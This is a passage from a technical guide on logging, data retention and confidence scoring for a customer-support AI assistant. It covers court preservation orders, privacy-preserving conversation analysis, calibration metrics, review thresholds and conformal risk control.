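The European Union's 2026 amendments also contain an exception, Article 4a, that allows companies to use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to look for bias in an AI system when other data won't do. The company must restrict and document access, use pseudonyms, share the data with nobody else, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These conditions show what lawmakers consider careful handling, and a team could reasonably apply them to any log of conversations.

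### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought against OpenAI by the New York Times and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Days later the judge refused to narrow the order, saying it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit.

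OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved on October 9. The company still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it still held some user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

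The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that persuaded the court: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it has complied. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

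The 20 million conversations came from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That period ended six months before the preservation order, so OpenAI was probably keeping most of them anyway. A company worried about courts demanding its logs should therefore pay at least as much attention to its ordinary retention period as to the rarer risk of a preservation order.

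A company should also prepare for a court order to preserve data. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises companies, recommend systems that can pause deletion for one region, product or group of users. Without them, a company may have to stop all deletion. They also conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying evidence.

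### Zero-retention contracts

The preservation order did not affect business customers with a zero-data-retention contract. Under such a contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers, so OpenAI said it had nothing to preserve. For other companies that build on its models, OpenAI's standard policy was to remove prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days.

For the support company, such a contract would stop customers' conversations from accumulating at the provider, but not in the company's own log. The drawback is that the provider would have no copy to examine if an answer went wrong, so the company's log would be the only record.

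### Studying conversations without reading them

Some questions don't require anyone to read individual conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use its Claude models while keeping staff away from the raw text. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
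2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. A larger model reads a random selection of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. A final model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

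Staff see the titles and descriptions. The support company could use such a system to discover that questions about a new product have doubled, without choosing topics in advance or opening any chats.

A company that sees only summaries of clustered conversations would be much less likely to discover the wrong return limit. If 20 customers a day ask about returning sale items, a cluster for one day would be too small to keep, or the algorithm would merge those questions into a large group about returns. A week's conversations would include 140 of them, enough for a separate cluster. Even then, the description would probably be something like "customers ask whether they can return discounted goods," because the summaries cover what customers asked, while the error is a single number in the answer. The company could have the model summarize answers as well, but a summary might still omit the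 number, and nobody could check the exact wording without opening a conversation. A very rare failure, such as showing three customers someone else's order, would not appear at all because the system drops small clusters.

The privacy protection is also incomplete. *Clio* (2024), the paper by Tamkin and colleagues that introduced the system, acknowledges that identifying details might slip through several stages, especially if the stages tend to fail on the same conversations. It also warns that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone. Annamalai and colleagues have since shown that layered safeguards like these can still leak private information. Anthropic began a pilot for outside researchers in August 2026 and commissioned an independent privacy audit, whose testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit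 assumed too weak an adversary. They favor formal guarantees, which are mathematical limits on how much the results can reveal about any one person. A company should therefore treat the summaries as less sensitive than the conversations but not as anonymous, and think carefully before publishing them.

### How long to keep the text

The best reason to keep more data is that some failures are discovered late. Some of the silent failures Wu describes lasted 60 days, and privacy limits on reading conversations slowed Anthropic's investigation of its 2025 bugs. Finding rare failures also requires a large store of answers. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about 15 times in 30 days of full text but, on average, less than once in six months of a 1% sample. A company that has kept old answers can grade them again when it gets a better judge model.

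Each additional month of stored prompts and responses adds to the text that could leak or that a court could demand, and nobody will ever read most of it. Metadata can also replace some of this text. For example, if the logs include a hash of each page used in a response, the company can still find the customers affected by an outdated page after deleting what they wrote.

The company can decide how long to keep conversations by measuring how late complaints arrive. Suppose that 70% arrive within a week, 92% within 30 days and 97% within 90 days. At 50,000 conversations a day, the company would store 350,000, 1.5 million or 4.5 million conversations. Extending the period from a week to 30 days gives the team the text behind another 22% of complaints, while extending it to 90 days adds only 5% more and triples the amount that could leak. For questions about orders and refunds, 30 days looks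 about right. An online pharmacy, where nearly every message concerns someone's health, might reasonably choose a week and accept having no text for 30% of complaints.

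## Measuring how confident the system is in an answer

A confidence score is the signal most likely to arrive before the customer reads a mistake, but it can be badly wrong. For example, the assistant's answer about the 60-day return limit scored 0.93, so it went out without a check. Teams produce these scores in four main ways, none of which directly measures whether the answer is true.

### Token probabilities

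A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact text:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of tokens. The product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.36 and an answer of 60 tokens gets 0.05. Teams therefore usually normalize for length by averaging the logarithms:

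score = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T]

Both answers now score 0.95. But the average can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose the assistant writes a 20-token answer in which "60", the return limit, had a probability of only 0.5 and every other token had 0.99. The score is still 0.96. If an answer depends on a number, the team should look at the probability of that number as well as the average.

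Token probabilities also measure the model's confidence in a particular wording rather than in the fact it expresses. "You have 14 days" and "you can return it for two weeks" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them, so a well-known fact can get a low score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that training and sampling settings often skew the probabilities.

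One way around the wording problem is to turn the check into a yes-or-no question. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give the model its own answer, ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No," and read the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

This takes one extra call that generates a single token.

Token probabilities are least useful when a model reasons before it answers, because the real uncertainty comes earlier, in the reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C," the probability of "C" in the final answer is heavily biased.

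Many of the newest commercial models don't return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs setting from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but according to a later forum reply to J_Kvt, they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the setting as "ignored" in the interface that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, so a request for probabilities produces neither numbers nor an error.

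Access to logprobs can also end without notice. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests began to fail after working the day before. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

### Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told each model to return its answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. This method works with any model and uses only a few extra tokens.

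The percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer, and models tend to give round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' tests on one set of questions, models without built-in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. If the support assistant puts 95% on 30,000 answers a day, the team can't tell from the percentage which to check first.

Michael and colleagues compared the confidence percentages stated by GPT-4o and two Llama models with the models' token probabilities. The stated percentages were often slightly closer to the models' real accuracy, but the models had reasoned before answering, which put the token probabilities at a disadvantage.

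An answer may contain several claims, and a single confidence score for all of them is hard to interpret. If the assistant explains how to print a return label but gives the wrong return deadline, 90% might be a fair score for most of the text but not for the deadline. It's better to ask separately for the probability that the deadline is right.

### Sampling several answers

A team can also send the same prompt several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures agreement in meaning rather than wording. In its simplest form it takes four steps:

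1. Generate several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, and a second language model can check this.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Combine the shares: H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the sale jacket five times:

- "You have 60 days to return it."
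- "Sale items can go back within 60 days."
- "The return limit for this jacket is 60 days."
- "You have 14 days to return it."
- "Sale items are final and can't be returned."

The three groups contain three, one and one of the five answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if each had a different one. Comparing exact wording would also give 1.61, because no two of the sentences are identical.

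The entropy is a single value for the whole question, so it doesn't score individual answers. Hu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers, from confidence that a specific answer is correct. A product team can score one answer by the share of samples that agree with it. In this example, the wrong limit of 60 days scores 0.6 and the correct limit of 14 days scores 0.2.

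*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between whether one answer is right and how often the model gets that question right. Sampling is a natural way to estimate how consistently a model answers. Knowing that the model gives the correct limit 70% of the time helps the team decide whether to let it handle such questions, but doesn't identify which customers didn't get the correct limit.

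With prompt caching, five samples can cost about twice as much as one. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the support request logged earlier, with 4,310 tokens in and 96 out, would cost about 4.8 cents, and five separate requests would cost 24 cents. If the provider caches the prompt after the first request and charges the lower rate for reading it again, the total for five falls to about 9.5 cents. At 50,000 questions a day, that is roughly $2,400 a day more than taking one sample per question. These figures exclude the cost of comparing the answers' meanings and of any reasoning tokens, which each sample would generate afresh.

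Samples can also agree because the model is biased toward one answer, rather than because it knows the answer. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Raising the temperature makes samples more varied, but OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature setting when they use reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

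As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is right. To build one, a team collects a few thousand answers with known ground truth, saves the activations for each, and fits a set of weights:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a learned weight for each of them and b is a learned constant. The model has already computed h to write the answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, makes this point about probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed to catch misuse. Yang and colleagues also found that simple probes offered a good trade-off between computation and performance for estimating how often a model would get a question right.

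The drawback of probes is that they require the model's activations. A company can read these if it runs an open-weight model, but generally not if it calls someone else's model over the internet.

Providers can also examine the internal activity of their own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method at Anthropic that turns activations into readable text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper in January 2026 on making probes ready for live products. Both January papers are about catching misuse, so they are only indirect evidence on whether internal activity can expose a wrong return limit.

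| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider, or an open-weight model | Almost none | How likely the wording was |
| Yes-or-no check | Same | One short call | How likely the model is to endorse the answer |
| Stated percentage | Any model | A few tokens | A number the model writes about its answer |
| Sampling | Any model | Several answers plus comparisons | How consistently the model answers the question |
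| Probe | The model's activations and labeled answers | Almost none to run, labeling to build | Patterns that accompanied right and wrong answers in the training data |

### Checking the scores against the truth

Whatever the method, the team has to compare the scores with ground truth. Suppose a model scores 1,000 answers at 90% and 780 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 12 points. Real scores vary, so analysts usually sort answers into bands, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and average the gaps:

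calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average score in the band|

The result depends partly on how many bands the analyst chooses. The Brier score avoids bands. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the 1,000 answers it is:

0.78 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.22 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.186

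If the model had assigned 78% confidence to every answer, the Brier score would have been 0.172, so overconfidence accounts for about 0.014 of the total. The rest comes from giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a confidence score of 0.7 is a perfect estimate of that frequency, but the expected Brier score for a single answer is still 0.21 rather than zero. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score for single answers equals the squared error in estimating the frequency plus the variance in whether the answers are right.

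Calibration is different from ranking, which is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For detecting errors, ranking answers correctly matters more than calibration. Since the support assistant is right 98% of the time, a program that assigns 0.98 confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.02, but it can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Another program gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5. Its calibration error is 0.40 and its Brier score 0.16, both much worse. A team that chose by either measure would pick the first program, even though only the second separates all 1,000 errors from the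 right answers.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on 11 models, most of them open-weight. The table gives average results for four of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

| Method | Calibration error, SciQ | Calibration error, PopQA | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
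| Stated percentage | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| True-or-false check | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The probe ranked answers best on both sets, and the model's stated percentage did worst of the four methods. This is a problem for companies that use commercial models, because a stated percentage is often the only cheap score they can get. However, the models tested included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones appear to state their confidence better.

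### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward. The models' average confidence in their answers was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

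These subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. Each model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than the true probability did.

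Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for other models. The exact figures won't carry over to a support desk, because guessing a lifespan is an unusual task and a model may have seen the life tables in training. But the direction of the error will probably be the same. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, and it appears whenever confidence is only loosely related to difficulty.

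An overall average can hide this pattern. Suppose 45,000 of the assistant's daily questions are easy, and it gets 99.5% of them right with an average score of 97%. The other 5,000 are hard, and it gets 84.5% of them right with an average score of 93%. Overall, confidence is 96.6% and accuracy is 98%, so the assistant looks slightly too cautious. But it is overconfident by 8.5 points on the hard questions, which produce 775 of the 1,000 serious errors. The company should therefore calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each type of question, such as returns, billing and delivery.

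More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

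ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence at the top is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy and practically tied for the best Brier score. Two models with nearly equal accuracy make a better comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.213, which is almost exactly what it would have got by putting 69% on every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 69.0% of the time and scored 0.145. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages therefore added almost nothing by this measure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were informative.

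Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses given 25% confidence. This is a harsh comparison because random guesses are reliably wrong three times in four, which makes their confidence easy to calibrate. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still did better than they would have by giving every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy.

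### How training affects the scores

Part of the overconfidence may come from the last stages of training. Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, teaches it to give each answer a probability that matches how often the answer occurs in the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for good answers, so an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives gains probability with each round until the model gives it almost all the probability. They argue that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect.

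They tested this by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data and measuring it on seven tasks:

| Version | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped. The abstract's claim that the other two methods "degraded confidence reliability" fits these results less well, because calibration error fell with both and only DPO made the ranking worse. Xie and colleagues explain the drop in error by the models becoming more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model's scores than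 of what damaged them. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the method might help less with a company's own questions.

The original model's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. On a set of trivia questions, 25.0% of its answers scored below 0.1 and 30.6% scored below 0.9, so only 5.6% fell in between. After supervised fine-tuning, 1.6% scored below 0.1 and 83.5% scored below 0.9, so 81.9% fell in between. A team choosing a threshold has far more control with the fine-tuned model's scores.

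### Scores that barely depend on the answer

A confidence score would be hard to trust if it changed whenever someone reworded the prompt. Xia and colleagues tested this with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question." When the answer kept its meaning, most scores barely moved. On SciQ and PopQA, the typical variation ranged from 0.01 for several methods to 0.11 for one of the probes. Such variation could still push a borderline answer across a threshold. The team did not reword the questions, so the result doesn't show what happens when one customer writes "Can I return this?" and another asks the same thing in a long, angry message.

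Xia and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they sampled ten answers to each question and compared the scores of answers with different meanings. The scores should have differed, since two conflicting answers usually can't both be right. For stated percentages, the average difference beyond ordinary variation was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. The true-or-false check did better, at 0.18 and 0.25. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers, had a difference of 0.00 on both sets because its score can't depend on the answer. The researchers did not test sampling methods because their own measures depend on sampling.

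If this holds for the support assistant, "14 days" and "60 days" could get nearly the same percentage, because the score would mainly reflect how hard the question looks. Such a score can still do well in the usual tests. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a scorer that knew how difficult each question was and ignored the answers had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The company can check for this by writing one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 100 questions and counting how often the correct one scores higher.

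### Errors that every sample repeats

All four methods can miss an error that comes from the source document, such as the wrong return limit, which the model copied from an outdated policy page. The token "60" would have had a high probability because it was on the page. Five samples would probably have agreed, giving an entropy of 0. A high confidence percentage from the model would have been reasonable, and a probe would have had little to detect, because the model had processed the page correctly. The score of 0.93 was reasonable as a measure of whether the answer matched the document, but nobody had measured whether the document was current.

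The same thing happens when a model learned a false fact in training or the system prompt contains last year's rule. A team can estimate how common such errors are by taking 200 answers that reviewers have marked wrong, regenerating each one five times, and counting the cases in which all five repeat the mistake. If there are 120 such cases, sampling can't catch more than about 40% of the company's errors. To catch the rest, the team has to compare answers with a source outside the model, such as the live policy database.

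### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the accuracy the team has observed for answers with similar scores. In the example of 1,000 answers, it would change 90% to 78% and lower the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.172. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. With enough data, a table of the observed accuracy in each band of scores also works.

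Suppose reviewers check a random 2,000 of the assistant's answers and find 40 serious errors:

| Raw score | Average raw score | Answers | Right | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 0.98 | 1,500 | 1,497 | 99.8% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.90 | 370 | 365 | 98.6% |
| Below 0.80 | 0.70 | 130 | 98 | 75.4% |

The corrected scores are easier to use because the company now knows that about one in four answers in the lowest band is seriously wrong. But that band has only 130 answers, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 33%. If reviewers had checked 200 answers instead of 2,000, they would have found about four errors, too few to correct the scores.

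Recalibration doesn't help find an individual mistake. It raised the score of the answer with the wrong return limit from 0.93 to 0.986. Because the correction keeps answers in the same order, apart from ties, it can't get better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In Xia and colleagues' results, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of token probabilities on PopQA from 0.39 to 0.28 but left AUROC at 0.84. On SciQ, where the calibration error was already low, it rose from 0.08 to 0.10.

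The correction was fitted and tested on separate parts of each question set, so the figures don't show how long it stays accurate in a live product. It can become inaccurate as soon as the questions change. For example, if answers about a new product make up a tenth of the middle band and the assistant gets only 80% of those right, the band's error rate rises from 1.4% to 3.3%, while the table still lists 98.6% accuracy.

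A model update can have a larger effect. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 had Brier scores of 0.191, 0.149 and 0.103. Each version was better than the last, but a correction fitted to Opus 4.1 could easily have been wrong for Opus 4.6. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, called a snapshot, so they can at least choose when to switch. OpenAI lists only one snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, with the same name as the model.

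The company should therefore fit a new correction whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the document search or the wording of the request for a percentage. Between changes, reviewers can check a few hundred random answers a month and compare the number of errors with the number expected from the table above, which is ten for 500 answers. Twelve errors would be unremarkable, but 20 would be a good reason to stop relying on the corrected scores until reviewers have labeled a new batch. The log should keep the raw score and the scorer's version alongside the corrected score. Otherwise the company can't recalculate old scores, and a change in the correction could look like a change in the assistant.

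## Setting a confidence threshold and handling low-confidence answers

A confidence score is useful only once the company has decided which scores are too low and what the software should do with those answers. The company should decide how to handle the answers before it sets the threshold, because the right threshold depends on that choice. If the software only adds a warning to low-scoring answers, the company can flag far more of them than if a person has to read each one.

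### What to do with a low-scoring answer

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer and link to the official page | A mistake would be expensive and the customer can look up the answer | Most of the withheld answers were right |
| Ask the customer to clarify | The question has several readings | Annoys customers whose question was clear |
| Retry with more search or a stronger model | The information exists but the assistant missed it | Repeats the mistake if the source is wrong |
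| Send it to a person | Large sums, irreversible actions, unusual cases | Slow and expensive |
| Show it with a warning | Low stakes and an answer that is easy to check | Customers may ignore the warning |

The right response to a low score also depends on its cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend abstaining when the question is ambiguous, and searching for more information or training the model further when the model lacks knowledge. If the question is ambiguous in a chat, asking for clarification is usually better than abstaining, because the customer knows which of her three orders she means. A single score doesn't distinguish the two causes, but sampled answers can. If five samples disagree because they assume different orders, the assistant should ask. If they give different limits for the same jacket,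 it should search again.

A retry is cheap compared with human review. Rerunning the request logged earlier costs about 3.8 cents, before any reasoning tokens, at the GPT-6.2 Astra prices listed in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. It makes sense to retry first and send a reviewer only the answers that still score badly.

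The software should retry only once, though, rather than until an answer passes. Suppose that on a question the assistant gets wrong, each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer with a high score. Over three retries, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 49%.

### The trade-off between errors and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers without anyone checking. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score helps separate right answers from wrong ones, also lowers the error rate among the answers that customers see directly. The risk–coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage. If the score is useless, the curve is flat, because flagging answers at random leaves the same 2% error rate among the rest.

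The next table gives points on such a curve for the support assistant, using a weaker score than the one in the recalibration example.

| Share flagged | Answers flagged | Errors among them | Error rate in the rest | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2.00% | 0 hours |
| 5% | 2,500 | 430 | 1.20% | 125 hours |
| 10% | 5,000 | 600 | 0.89% | 250 hours |
| 20% | 10,000 | 760 | 0.60% | 500 hours |
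| 40% | 20,000 | 900 | 0.33% | 1,000 hours |

If the company flags the lowest-scoring 10% of answers, it catches 600 of the 1,000 errors. About 12% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.89% of the rest. Reviewing the flagged answers at three minutes each takes 250 hours a day, or about 36 people working seven hours. Doubling the number of reviewers would catch only another 160 errors.

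How much human review a product needs depends heavily on how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, a much harder job than customer support. Each agent gave a verdict, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and a confidence percentage. The study set thresholds on half of the cases, aiming for 76% correct verdicts after human review, and tested them on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's percentages were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.681 against 0.601).

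Some models give only a few distinct confidence scores, which limits the choice of threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different percentages in the whole test, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

A threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data. When Chatrath and colleagues picked thresholds that just met their targets on the first half of the data, only 46% passed the statistical test on the second half. When they aimed five percentage points above their targets, 95% passed.

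### Letting costs set the threshold

Reviewing an answer is worthwhile if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review:

chance that the answer is wrong > cost of a review ÷ (cost of an error × share of errors that reviewers correct)

Suppose a review costs $1.50, a serious error costs the company $40 in refunds and staff time, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors in the answers they check. The company should then review any answer with more than a 4.2% chance of being wrong ($1.50 ÷ (0.9 × $40)).

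Whether to flag more answers depends on the error rate among the added answers, not the average among all flagged answers. Going from 5% to 10% flagged adds 2,500 answers, of which 170 (6.8%) are wrong, so the extra review pays for itself. Going from 10% to 20% adds 5,000 answers, of which only 160 (3.2%) are wrong. The company would lose money reviewing them, even though 7.6% of all flagged answers would still be wrong. The total daily cost of reviews and of errors that reach customers is therefore lowest of the three at 10%, at about $25,900, compared with $28,300 at 5% and $27,600 at 20%.

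If an error cost $100, the break-even chance would fall to 1.7%, and flagging 20% would be worthwhile. The company should probably set different thresholds for different questions, since a wrong refund amount costs far more than wrong opening hours. The cost estimates will be rough, and they should include the customer's wait, because a reviewer may take an hour to get to a three-minute question on a busy evening.

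### Conformal risk control

Sometimes a company has a fixed limit on errors instead of a cost for each one. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps to such a limit on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a set of labeled cases and a loss, which is a number for how bad the outcome of each case would be at a given threshold. They then choose the lowest threshold λ that satisfies:

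[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R(λ) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labeled cases, R(λ) is their average loss at threshold λ, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit.

Suppose the company wants answers that are both shown and wrong to make up less than 1% of all requests. The loss is 1 if an answer is shown and wrong and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If k labeled cases are shown and wrong at a given threshold, the formula reduces to:

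(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 2,000 labeled cases, k can be at most 19, because (19 + 1) ÷ 2,001 is just under 1% and (20 + 1) ÷ 2,001 is 1.05%. A typical sample of 2,000 answers contains 40 errors, so the threshold must flag at least 21 of them. On the curve above, this means flagging about 8% of all answers.

The formula adds 1, the worst possible loss, because the outcome of the next request is not yet known. If that request resembles the labeled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 2,001 cases in the combined set. Its expected loss is then at most the average over that set, which the formula keeps below 1%.

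The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The labeled cases and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix of questions and their order makes no difference.
- The loss has an upper limit.
- Raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case.

The second and third hold here, since a stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers shown. The labels must also be correct, and checking 2,000 answers at three minutes each takes 100 hours.

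Even then, the 1% is an average over both new requests and the random choice of labeled cases, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A company that happened to draw an easy sample could have a true rate above 1%. To be 95% confident about its own threshold, it could choose the threshold on one set of labeled cases and count the wrong answers shown in a second. With 2,000 cases in the second set, it could accept at most 12 such errors instead of 19.

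#### Why the error rate among shown answers can be higher

The limit applies to all requests, including those whose answers are withheld. If the company had to withhold half of its answers because the score was poor, it could show 25,000 a day, 475 of them wrong. Those errors would be 0.95% of all requests, which is within the limit, but 1.9% of the answers shown.

The company can't fix this by putting the error rate among shown answers into the same formula, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises. If 2 of 100 shown answers are wrong, the rate is 2%. If a stricter threshold then removes 20 correct answers, the rate becomes 2.5%. This breaks the third assumption, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without that assumption the actual loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

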